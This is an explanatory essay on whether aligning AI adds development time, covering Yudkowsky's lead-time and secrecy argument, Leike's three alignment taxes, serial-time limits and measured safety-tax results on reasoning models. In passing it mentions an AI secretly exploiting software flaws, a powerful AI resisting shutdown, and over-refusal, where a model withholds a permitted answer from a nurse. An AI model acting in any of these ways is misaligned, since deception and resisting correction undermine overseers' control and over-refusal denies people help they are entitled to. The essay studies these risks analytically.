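# Does aligning AI take longer? Safety costs, lead time and the case for secrecy

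## The argument in outline

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) try to make their systems better at tasks, and they also try to make them safe. They do both in competition with one another, and some take more care than others. One argument about this situation runs in three steps:

1. Safety measures cost capability and time.
2. A careful project therefore needs a lead over less careful rivals, or one of them will reach a powerful system first.
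3. Keeping a lead requires closure, the practice of keeping code, designs and ideas from outsiders.

The argument goes back to two 2017 documents by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky 2017), from February, argues for the first step on the grounds that a safe system needs extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest methods. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November and MIRI published only in 2022, answers a researcher who had asked him what a good AGI project would look like. It combines all three steps, arguing that some research must stay secret because "tradeoffs between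 alignment and capabilities make the challenge unwinnable" unless some project has a reasonable lead. Yudkowsky wanted that lead to be a year or more.

His colleague Nate Soares had meanwhile listed problems that might force a leading team to stop and rebuild its system. The preface to *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* makes the same argument in the same order: alignment adds development time, so the project needs a lead of more than a year, so it needs closure and operational security to avoid losing that lead at once. Operational security means protecting whatever an organisation has decided to keep secret from theft or leaks.

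Suppose a careful project works out how to build a powerful but unsafe system L months before its nearest rival, and then needs another d months to make the system safe. If the rival does no safety work, the careful project finishes first only if its lead time, L, is larger than d. If the rival spends d′ months on safety, L only has to be larger than d − d′.

So a project needs a lead only if safety work takes extra calendar time, not just extra resources. That time has to fall after the powerful system is within reach, since safety work finished years earlier adds nothing to d. The rival has to be willing to skip most of that work. It also has to matter who finishes first. For Yudkowsky nothing matters more, because he expects a project that strips out the safeties and runs at full speed to destroy the world. Someone who expects only ordinary commercial harm from a careless rival would see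 finishing second mainly as losing a market.

The case for closure also assumes that the lead consists largely of knowledge. A rival can copy ideas quickly, but a lead that rests on chips or money mostly survives publication. Suppose the lead is 18 months and safety work takes 12. The careful project has six months to spare, but if leaked designs let the rival do its remaining 18 months of work in nine, the rival finishes first, and closure might have prevented this. If the lead is only three months and safety work still takes 12, secrecy helps only if it lets the lead quadruple. Closure can also increase d if it shuts out people who would have helped with the safety work.

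### Alignment and capability

Capability is how well a system performs tasks, whatever its aims. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers intend and accept their oversight. A program that excels at finding software flaws is highly capable whether it reports them to its developers or secretly exploits them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction by defining misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

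*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a different use of "alignment", in which a system counts as aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks users give it. Aligning a system in that sense means making it better at tasks, so the two goals could hardly compete. Some of the disagreement about whether alignment slows a project down is probably about what the word means.

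The kind of competition that matters for the argument is ordinary in engineering. Cars are a good example, because the US government has priced their safety equipment. In *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, Simons (2024) estimated that equipment linked to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) added $2,428 and 239 pounds to the average passenger car of model year 2019, or about 9% of its cost and 7% of its weight. The money could have gone into a better engine, and the added weight makes the car slower with the engine it has.

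Simons measured the cost of safety in dollars and pounds, not months, but safety work can also add months to a car's development. An engineer designing a side-impact beam can't spend that time improving the gearbox. A thicker roof pillar limits the design of the windows. A crash test can't happen until a car has been built, and if the car fails, the team must change the design, build another car and test again. Some safety equipment also makes a car more useful, though. The equipment that Simons priced includes rear-view cameras, which many drivers would want just for parking.

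AI developers face the same competition over researchers, chips and design. Yudkowsky's main example of a design choice is transparency, meaning how easily people can see what a system is doing internally. He expects that the more capable design will often be less transparent, so a careful project would have to turn down some designs that a careless project could use.

### How developers build a model

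Estimating this requires a few technical terms, for which Bengio and colleagues give standard definitions. Development begins with pre-training, in which a neural network learns patterns from an enormous body of text, images or other data over weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a use. Fine-tuning trains the model further on additional data, to fit it to a particular task or make it more useful in general. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The reward can come from people's judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Inference is the use of a trained model to produce an output, and inference compute is the computing power this takes. Many models answer hard questions better when they can use more of it on intermediate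 steps.

Developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both to make a model more capable, such as by teaching it to write better code, and to align it, such as by teaching it to refuse to help with a crime. They often do both in the same stretch of work, so it can be hard to tell how much of the cost is for alignment.

### Three kinds of alignment tax

Researchers call the disadvantages of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, divided it into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

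The performance tax is the part of the alignment tax that takes the form of lower task performance. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores a lower Z′, the tax on that capability is the difference. Leike prefers to measure it as the extra inference compute the aligned model needs to reach Z. If the model has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one, it needs twice the compute, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. (Leike puts it at 40%, which is right if the four answers come on top of a first attempt.) The tax is negative when alignment training makes a model better at something.

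The development tax covers the labour, money and computing power that alignment takes during development, including researchers' time, chips for the extra training and pay for the people who rate the model's answers. Leike's example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. His "pretty rough" guess was that developing it cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so a language model ten times larger would have taken a similar amount of effort. The tax should therefore shrink as a share of the total as models grow, although Leike adds that a more expensive model also justifies a larger alignment team.

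The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained base model into a sufficiently aligned one. For the first chat assistants, this process had several steps. Developers collected prompts, then example answers, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then collected people's comparisons between answers, trained a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Finally, they had people evaluate the result. Most of these steps needed some repetition and debugging. The length of the tax also depends on how much alignment counts as sufficient. A developer who wants a polite assistant can stop far sooner than one who wants good evidence that a system would never resist correction.

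Many technical papers use "alignment tax" for the performance part alone. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures the safety tax by both the loss of general capability and how complicated a technique is to implement, which covers some of the development tax. Neither measure includes calendar time, so a method could score close to zero on both and still delay a project by months.

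### Which costs delay a project

A developer with enough money can offset much of the performance and development taxes. It can run the aligned model on more chips until performance recovers, and hire a separate team for the alignment work so that nobody leaves the capability work. But chips and good researchers are scarce, and a project that cannot get more of them has to take them from other work. In that case, either tax causes delay.

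Serial time is harder to shorten by adding teams. It is the time a set of steps takes when each must wait for the one before. Suppose the alignment work on a new system would take one team 60 months. Six of those months are serial, and any number of teams could share the other 54 months of work. Nine teams would finish in 12 months and 54 teams in seven, but no number of teams would finish in less than six.

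The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, makes the same point about research in general. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test an improvement, probably several times over. AI experiments also have this "serial depth", because some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run in parallel, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. Trammell is writing about the pace of AI progress, not alignment, but the same limit applies to safety experiments.

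The limit also applies to capability research, where it has the opposite effect, because a rival's remaining work also has a serial part that money cannot remove. The limit can also change. A good simulator lets engineers run tests in parallel instead of in sequence, and Trammell thinks that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones, because they can start from identical knowledge and share all their records.

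Leike reached a similar ranking of the taxes when he considered using AI systems to do alignment research. These systems do not have to win customers, so it matters less if they are expensive for the work they do. If the alignment work for a new generation of models would cost 1% of that generation's development budget before any tax, a performance tax of 1,000% on the systems doing the work would raise this to 11%, which a developer could probably afford. Leike argues that lost time is a more serious problem, because if alignment falls behind capability, the remaining option is to slow or pause AI progress, which would require very difficult coordination.

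### Paying the tax or reducing it

There are other ways to deal with the tax besides having a lead. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a 2020 talk called "Current work in AI alignment", distinguished between getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it. In an encyclopedia entry, markovial and Dakara describe the first as a matter of will, in which companies, governments and others accept the tax and hold a system back until it is aligned. The second is technical. Researchers can advance the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align, or find ways to align the kinds that developers already use.

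The entry also describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, an aligned system has no performance left, so the choice is between unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. According to the entry, the tax probably lies in between, which is also the only range where a lead could make a difference.

Policy work mostly helps developers pay the alignment tax. *Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (Shah, 2019), a commentary on an earlier version of Christiano's scheme, describes part of that scheme as improving our ability to pay technical taxes, and notes that better coordination in general often helps with this. If every developer agreed to do the same safety work, d′ would rise to equal d, and the careful project would need almost no lead. Technical work can reduce d itself. If a rival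 does no safety work, a project that halves the time its own safety work takes needs only half the lead.

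## Why building an aligned system should take longer

In 2017 Yudkowsky estimated how much longer it would take to build an aligned system. He compared two projects with the same ideas about how to build advanced AI and similar computing power. One hurries where it can, but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. He claimed that the careful project would ordinarily need at least two more years or 50% more serial time than the careless one, whichever is less.

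The threshold therefore depends on how long the careless project takes:

| Careless project | 50% of that | Extra time claimed | Careful project takes at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 1 year | 3 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| 6 years | 3 years | 2 years | 8 years |

Beyond four years, the claimed minimum delay becomes a smaller percentage of the project's length. Two extra years would add only 20% to a ten-year project. If the two projects start together, the careful one finishes later by at least the time in the third column, which fits the lead of a year or more that Yudkowsky asked for later that year.

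A 25% chance of success is a low standard, since a project could fail almost three times in four and still count as careful. Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin* sets an even lower one, a significant chance that anyone survives. A project aiming for 95% would presumably take longer still. But the careful project can stop at a limited system that carries out particular tasks, while the careless one goes all the way to superintelligence. The limited system should be quicker to build, so safety work causes a delay only if it takes longer than the time saved.

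### Rockets, shuttles and surgeons

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from outside AI. He thinks it is normal for a project to take at least 50% longer if it has to meet a strict version of any one of six demands:

- safety of any kind
- working properly in a new situation that happens only once and that nobody can test in advance
- withstanding strong forces
- reliably avoiding a single catastrophic failure
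- holding up when a powerful search for solutions pushes the system into unusual behaviour
- matching complicated details of what the user wants

An advanced AI would face most of these at once, and Yudkowsky says a project that faces two or more of them would need extraordinary luck to avoid taking 50% longer.

Yudkowsky draws his examples from engineering, software and medicine. Engineers check a space probe with unusual care because they can't correct it after launch. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into stopping it from exploding. NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, kept their code more minimal than that of larger Linux projects and had to approve each element. Bureaucracy accounts for some of the premium on hospital equipment, but Yudkowsky thinks the premium for real safety alone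 is still over 50%. He also suggests that surgeons take at least 50% longer to operate on people than they would to operate on large plants if killing one plant in ten were acceptable.

The loss of Mariner 1, a NASA probe launched in 1962, shows why engineers check so much. According to Air & Space's *Practicing Safe Software*, one of the two radar systems guiding the rocket failed during launch. The rocket could still have flown using the other, but someone had left a single bar out of a symbol in the guidance software. The computer therefore treated normal flight as erratic, and its corrections then made the flight erratic. A safety officer destroyed the rocket four and a half minutes after launch.

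The work it took to do better on the space shuttle is well documented. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes a flight program of about 420,000 lines, with another 1.4 million lines of code to build, test and simulate it. About 275 people supported the work. When they found a fault, they removed it, traced its cause, fixed whatever had let it go undetected, and then searched the rest of the program for similar faults. Each new release normally flew six to nine months after delivery. In the meantime, NASA tested the software with the flight hardware, and crews trained.

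*They Write the Right Stuff*, a magazine profile of the shuttle team, reports that the last three versions of the team's software had one error each, while commercial programs of equivalent complexity would have had 5,000. The 5,000 figure may be too high. Gerard Holzmann, writing about spacecraft software, gives an industry rule of thumb of roughly one remaining defect per thousand lines, or about 420 for a program of this size, which is still about 420 times the shuttle's count.

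Yudkowsky lists five ways in which strict requirements usually add time:

1. Developers have more to build. This can mean whole new components, properties that every part of the system must have, or many small local additions.
2. They need more rounds of adjustment to make the system match a complicated target.
3. Ideas and changes take longer to get through the organisation's approval process.
4. Tests last longer and go deeper, on single functions as well as on the whole system.
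5. Some fast or easy solutions are off limits.

Most of this list applies to the shuttle. Its developers maintained more than three lines of code that never flew for every line that did, and the months of testing before each flight were largely done one step after another.

Developers also have to show that the system is safe, which is harder than making it safe. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government, argued that developers should bear the burden of proof, and that the need for evidence will affect many aspects of how they build the software. Testing alone can't supply this evidence. For example, the National Research Council says testing can't demonstrate failure rates as low as one in ten million operating hours within a program's lifetime. A single computer would take more than a thousand years to run for that long.

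### What a careful AI project would do differently

Yudkowsky expects some of the delay to come from components that a careless project wouldn't build. A careful project needs tools for seeing what the system is doing, and perhaps a second AI, trained on different data, to check the first for problems. It also has to build whatever makes the system pursue what people really want, while a careless project might settle for a reward button or for training the system to obey orders.

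Other delays come from restrictions on design. In parts of the system that people must be able to trust, the project can't use an enormous neural network that nobody can inspect. It lets the AI improve only parts of itself that are small, fairly safe and not vital to understand, so its programmers must write by hand some of what the careless project gets from its AI's self-improvement. When someone proposes a new optimisation method, the rest of the team has to adapt it to the safety design and check it. The project may also be unable to rent Amazon's computers, because it doesn't trust Amazon with the code.

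Human oversight also takes time. If every major step needs a person's approval, the system can't go faster than the people approving it. Before letting the AI act, programmers might have a long conversation with it about what it expects to happen, while colleagues slow it down to examine its internal reasoning. If something surprising happens, a careful team stops to find out why, whereas a careless team would try patches until the system seemed to run again.

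Yudkowsky also argues more generally that engineers who don't know which part of a system will fail have to overengineer all of it. Some Roman bridges have stood for two thousand years, which their builders probably never intended, because the builders didn't understand bridges well enough to avoid making them much stronger than necessary. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 because of its O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers who knew the seals would fail could have strengthened only those, but without that knowledge they would have had to strengthen every part. Yudkowsky expects that the builders of the first advanced AI won't know which part will fail either.

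He doesn't think much depends on his particular list. Anyone with a concrete plan for aligning an AI will have some list of precautions, and one of the important ones will probably take several times as much work as it first seemed to need. That is reasonable to expect of a difficult project, but extra work doesn't always mean a later finish.

### From extra work to extra months

Suppose a careless project takes 100 weeks. A careful version needs another 80 weeks of safety work, but separate teams can do 60 weeks of it during the capability work. The other 20 weeks of work, such as testing the finished system, has to wait until the capability work is done, so the careful project takes 120 weeks.

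Now suppose that the project has ten stages, and each must pass a six-week review before the next can start. The reviews add 60 weeks, so the careful project takes 160 weeks, even if each review needs only one week of labour and the reviewers spend the other five waiting for test results. Yudkowsky's threshold for a 100-week project is 50 extra weeks. Ten weeks of safety labour would therefore cause a delay that exceeds the threshold, while the 80 weeks of labour in the first example would not.

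Faster tools can make reviews a larger proportional delay. If tools cut the building time from 100 weeks to 50 but each review still takes six weeks, the reviews add 120% to the building time instead of 60%.

The project could instead keep building during each review and go back if the review finds a problem. If two of the ten reviews find problems and each problem wastes six weeks of building, the delay falls from 60 weeks to 12, plus repair time. This seems fine when a mistake only costs money, but it defeats the purpose of a review meant to decide whether the next stage is safe to run.

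Most of Yudkowsky's engineering comparisons are about cost or effort, so it would help to have a way to convert these into time. COCOMO II, a model for estimating software projects, offers a rough one. In the University of Southern California's *USC COCOMOII.1997 Reference Manual* (1997), the time to develop a program at a normal pace is

months = 2.66 × (person-months)^e

where a person-month is the work one person does in a month. The exponent e is 0.33 for a familiar, well-run project and rises to about 0.38 for one that is unprecedented and badly organised. With e at 0.33, a project of 100 person-months takes about 12.2 months, and one of 150 person-months takes about 13.9. So 50% more labour means only about 14% more time, or 17% with the higher exponent. To make a project take 50% longer, the labour would have to roughly triple.

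This is a problem for anyone who infers "50% more time" from "50% more work". But some of Yudkowsky's examples are far more extreme. If NASA's 100-fold cost per line were all labour, the formula would make the project about five times as long. The formula also describes typical software projects, in which managers can add staff as the work grows, so it would probably underestimate a delay caused mostly by reviews done one after another.

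Research may be harder to divide up than engineering. Soares gives a toy example in *A note about differential technological development*. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if doing so also completes all 900 shareable years.

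One commenter objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering can go much faster with more people, as it has in wartime. The reply was that nobody yet knows how to align an AGI even in principle, so alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Yudkowsky assumes that his two projects have the same ideas about capability, but not that anyone has already had the ideas needed for alignment. If the careful project has to wait for a new theory, it could easily take more than two extra years. Another commenter asked whether building an unaligned AGI also has a long serial part. If it does, some of the theory could be ready by the time the careless project finishes, and the gap would shrink.

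### Optimistic schedules

Yudkowsky suspects that people who expect alignment to add little time are making an ordinary planning mistake. He recalls an experiment in which students' best-case and average-case estimates for a project were indistinguishable, and the real outcome was usually slightly worse than their worst case. In a famous example from AI, researchers gave two undergraduates computer vision as a summer project. Because surprises usually make projects longer, planners should add time for them before knowing what they are.

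He also compares alignment to a software feature that affects every part of a new program and has to work the first time, in conditions that nobody can fully test. Few experienced managers would promise to include such a feature in only 10% more time than a team would need to build the program without it and cut every other corner too.

Large projects with strict safety requirements often run late. The National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration's 16 major projects to modernise air traffic systems. In 2005, eleven were over budget and nine were between two and twelve years late, mainly because of software. But the book reports similarly high rates of overrun for ordinary commercial software, so optimism probably affects the careless project as well.

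Suppose planners expect the careless project to take 24 months and the careful one 29. If both take twice as long as planned, the gap grows from five months to ten, but the careful project still takes only about 21% longer. For it to take 50% longer, planners would have to underestimate the safety work by a larger factor than the rest. They plausibly do, because a careless project can stop as soon as its system seems to work, while a careful one has to keep going until it finds out why the last test failed.

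### What the orthogonality thesis contributes

Yudkowsky was writing for people who already accepted the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. His *Orthogonality Thesis* explains it with an example in which very rich aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so an AI could use the same reasoning to make them simply because it wanted them. That is the weak form of the thesis. The strong form adds that the AI wouldn't need any mental defect or extra complication to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, so it could plan as well as an AI with kinder goals.

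Yudkowsky concludes that it is possible to build a nice AI, but also possible to try and fail, in which case the AI won't become nice on its own. The second conclusion matters for development time because, if enough intelligence always brought good goals with it, a careless project would also end up with an aligned system, and being careful would only waste time.

But the thesis is about which AIs could exist. Yudkowsky himself notes that it doesn't have to hold for every design or every way of building an AI. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people of treating "an unfriendly AI is possible" as if it meant "an unfriendly AI is likely". It describes a world in which an AI with human-compatible motivations is about as easy to build as any other, perhaps because a necessary step trains it to respond in ways people can understand. Most developers want such an AI, so in that world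 most would build one. *Orthogonality is expensive* adds that completely separating goals from intelligence takes a lot of resources, so real systems are unlikely to have that separation by default.

This is a good objection to deriving a two-year delay from the orthogonality thesis alone, but a weaker one to the proposition itself. Even if training gives an AI roughly the right goals, a careful project still has to check whether they are right enough and whether they will hold in untested situations. As Yudkowsky points out, alignment could be easy in theory and still take 50% longer in practice. The orthogonality thesis gives a reason to expect some extra work, but the estimate of how much comes almost entirely from the engineering comparisons.

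### Did Yudkowsky choose convenient comparisons?

Rockets, surgery and nuclear power are famous for strict safety requirements, so it isn't surprising that safety takes a lot of effort there. The comparisons are also hard to check because the careless versions mostly don't exist. For example, nobody records how long surgery takes on a large plant rather than a person.

Safety costs much less in some other fields. The car safety equipment that Simons priced came to about 9% of the cost of a car. Making software more reliable can also take relatively little extra labour. Softstar Systems' *SystemStar Guided Tour*, a guide to a program that uses COCOMO, puts the labour for software with very low required reliability at about 82% of that needed for normal reliability. Going from very low to normal therefore takes about 22% more labour or, by the formula above, 7% or 8% more time.

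Yudkowsky could fairly reply that normal reliability is not a strict demand. He picked his examples because they share features with advanced AI, such as conditions that engineers can't reproduce in advance and failures that they can't undo. If those are the features that slow projects down, space probes are a better guide than cars.

The main disagreement here is probably whether AI has those features. If developers can notice and correct an AI's mistakes after release, AI is much like ordinary software, which companies often release early and repair later. An extra 50% would then look high. If the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again, as Yudkowsky believes, even a space probe project is more forgiving than AI, because NASA could learn from losing Mariner 1 and launch another probe.

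### Would a careless rival get very far?

A project that cuts every corner may not be a realistic competitor. Customers won't pay much for a system that ignores instructions or deletes their files, so a company has to do some alignment work just to have a product. Cutting corners can also slow a project down. Jones estimates in *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* that finding and fixing bugs takes almost half of all spending on a large software system over 25 years. In figures from Softstar Systems, software with very low reliability saves labour at first but then needs about 23% more labour for maintenance.

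Yudkowsky's proposition is about the gap between a careful project and the most careless one possible, but a real company would usually be somewhere in between. If the careful project needs 24 months of serial safety work and customers force its rival to do 15 months of it, a lead of just over nine months is enough for the careful project to finish first.

However, customers pay only for the kinds of safety they can see. They will notice if an AI misunderstands them, but they can't easily tell whether it would resist being shut down once it became much more powerful. A rival could do all the work needed to sell its product and skip the work Yudkowsky cares about most. It could also use its most powerful system internally, for example to build the next one, and never need to sell it. In both cases the rival might save a lot of time. The expense of maintaining bad software is spread over many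 years, so it does little to deter a project that expects to win the race within months.

### The systems Yudkowsky imagined and the systems developers build

Parts of the 2017 list now look dated. Yudkowsky imagined programmers assembling an AI from many components, with enormous neural networks in some places and something easier to inspect wherever trust mattered. Today's leading models are enormous neural networks, and developers do much of the alignment work by training them further. Developers can't restrict the neural network to the less important parts of a system when it makes up nearly all of it. They also don't write separate code for each thing that people value.

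If a few more weeks of training can do what Yudkowsky thought would take many new components, most of the building work on his list would be unnecessary, and alignment could be much quicker than he expected. The delays that companies have measured are better evidence of how much time alignment adds than a comparison with rockets, at least for the models they have built so far.

Other items on the list carry over easily. A developer can still use a second AI to check the first, ask people to approve major actions, keep its code off other companies' computers, and stop to investigate when a model does something strange. These items are also the most likely to take serial time, because the project has to wait for people to understand something before it continues.

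The change in design could make the delay even longer. Yudkowsky's careful project would refuse to rely on a large network that it couldn't inspect, but the fastest known way to build a powerful AI now uses such a network. A project that kept to his standard would have to learn to understand these networks in detail or find another way to build AI, and either could take far more than two years. A project that accepts a network it only partly understands can move much faster, but it has to decide how much testing would make up for what it doesn't understand.

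## When alignment training lowers or raises performance

Developers align today's models mostly by training them further, which can damage skills the models already had. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and most skills depend on parameters that other skills also use. Training a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes may therefore also make it worse at translating French. Researchers call this loss of skills catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen with any further training, whether or not the training concerns safety.

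Alignment training can also make a model stop using an ability it still has. For example, a model may refuse to tell a nurse how much of a painkiller is fatal, even though it could answer correctly. This is called over-refusal. The nurse is no better off than if the model had lost the ability to answer, but the two problems need different fixes, and a maths test will usually detect only lost ability.

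### Measuring the loss

Researchers usually run a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, before and after alignment training and subtract one score from the other. The result depends on which earlier version of the model they compare against. A raw base model may respond to a question by writing more questions, so almost any assistant looks better by comparison. A model that already follows instructions starts with a higher score, so the comparison is more likely to show a loss.

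Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* instead measures the tax as the extra inference compute needed to restore the old score. If a model has to produce n answers instead of one on a share p of its tasks, the tax is p × (n − 1).

A drop in benchmark score can be converted into a rough estimate of the extra compute an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. Suppose the unaligned model gets a share Z of questions right and the aligned model gets Z′, a program can check every answer, and the aligned model tries again when it fails. If each attempt has the same chance of success, an extra attempt produces Z′ correct answers on average, so the aligned model needs (Z − Z′)/Z′ extra attempts per question. A fall from 60% to 50% then requires 20% more compute, and a fall from 60% to 20% requires 200% more.

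A model may fail some real questions on every attempt, no matter how much compute it uses. Retrying also doesn't help much when nobody can check the answers or when the model refuses every time. So the conversion works best for tasks like writing code that has to pass a set of tests, and works badly for open-ended advice.

### Early results

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested one of the mildest alignment methods in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They placed 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each question, without changing the network itself. On two tests of writing Python code, this made small models worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly at every size, although changing the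 test's format affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might reduce performance more.

OpenAI used a stronger method to train InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes training it on example answers and comparisons from about 40 contractors. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on reading comprehension, a test of common sense and French-to-English translation.

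The researchers then mixed some of the original kind of training back in, so each update also rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text. This reduced the drop in performance on every test and raised the common-sense score above GPT-3's, but the model still scored below GPT-3 on reading and translation. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well, because it undid much more of the gains from alignment training and never fully restored the reading scores.

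The contractors still preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it. Their approval isn't very surprising, because OpenAI had trained the model on their preferences, but contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. Leike also reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. Alignment training therefore improved performance at following instructions, and the main training run for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's.

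In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the performance of OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, as they trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general method behind InstructGPT. As the model's reward rose, its translation and reading scores kept falling, while its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. How much performance is lost therefore depends partly on when the developer stops training.

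The best remedy was simply to average the model's parameters from before and after reinforcement learning, choosing how much weight to give each version. This beat nearly all of the other methods tested. On two of three benchmarks it even beat replaying pre-training data, in amounts up to four times the alignment data, probably because the replayed sample covered only about 0.01% of the original pre-training data. But each remedy also lost some of the reward, so a developer still had to choose how much alignment to trade for how much skill.

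### The safety tax on reasoning models

The losses look much worse in an experiment on reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used three of these models in *Safety Tax*, each with 32 billion parameters. Other researchers had made all three by training the same ordinary chat model on worked solutions to hard problems.

Huang and colleagues then trained each model to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples and going through them five times. They compared two sets of examples. In DirectRefusal, the model "thinks" for a moment in a fixed form of words and refuses. In SafeChain, it reasons at length first. They tested reasoning on competition maths (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of maths problems (MATH500), and tested safety on 1,000 harmful prompts, using another model to judge the answers.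 For their main model, s1.1-32B, the results were:

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

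DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the average score by only seven points, but nearly a third of the answers were still harmful. By the retry formula above, restoring the average to its level before safety training would take about 95% more compute after DirectRefusal and 13% more after SafeChain, if the model could check its answers and could solve every question given enough attempts. Both assumptions are optimistic for competition maths.

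The other two models followed roughly the same pattern. DirectRefusal lowered each model's science test score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the LIMO model's score by eight points without making it safer, as its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. But the score of DeepSeek's model fell by only one point with SafeChain. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would have written itself.

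The second row of the table shows that reasoning training can also undo safety training. It had nothing to do with safety, yet it raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%. If each kind of training erases some of what the other taught, forgetting is at least part of the explanation, and reasoning well may not fundamentally conflict with refusing to help with crimes.

The procedure was also simpler than a serious developer would use. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's own final stage of training aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the model's reasoning. The researchers themselves trained only on refusals, in one case with the same short pattern of thought repeated a thousand times. An effect on the model's mathematical reasoning is therefore unsurprising.

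### Smaller losses in 2026

Huang later tested the guess about resemblance with another group. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training on it. If a rewrite ran too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original example.

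Most of the tests used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the 2025 model. Its average reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after ordinary training on DirectRefusal, but only to 48.7% after training on the rewritten version. The average safety score dropped slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%. At 32 billion parameters, the average reasoning score fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original examples and to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

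The benefit of rewriting depended on the data. Rewriting STAR-1, a more carefully written safety set, saved only 3.4 points, perhaps because the original examples had done less damage. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues kept the number of examples at 600 and varied how many the model had rewritten. Its accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten, which is fairly good evidence that the wording of the examples caused the harm.

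Xie and colleagues measured no loss in reasoning when they trained a model on rewritten data with QLoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model's reasoning average rose slightly, to 59.2%, and its safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%. This result deserves some caution because QLoRA with the original data left the safety score at exactly 38.3%, as if the training had barely changed the model, and it is odd that rewording the examples would make so large a difference.

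*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests a method that corrects the model token by token (roughly, word by word) on answers it produces during training. Averaged over five model set-ups, both safety and reasoning were worst with examples from an outside model, better with examples the model had written in advance, and best with correction during training. Because safety and reasoning improved together, these results don't fit a simple trade-off between them.

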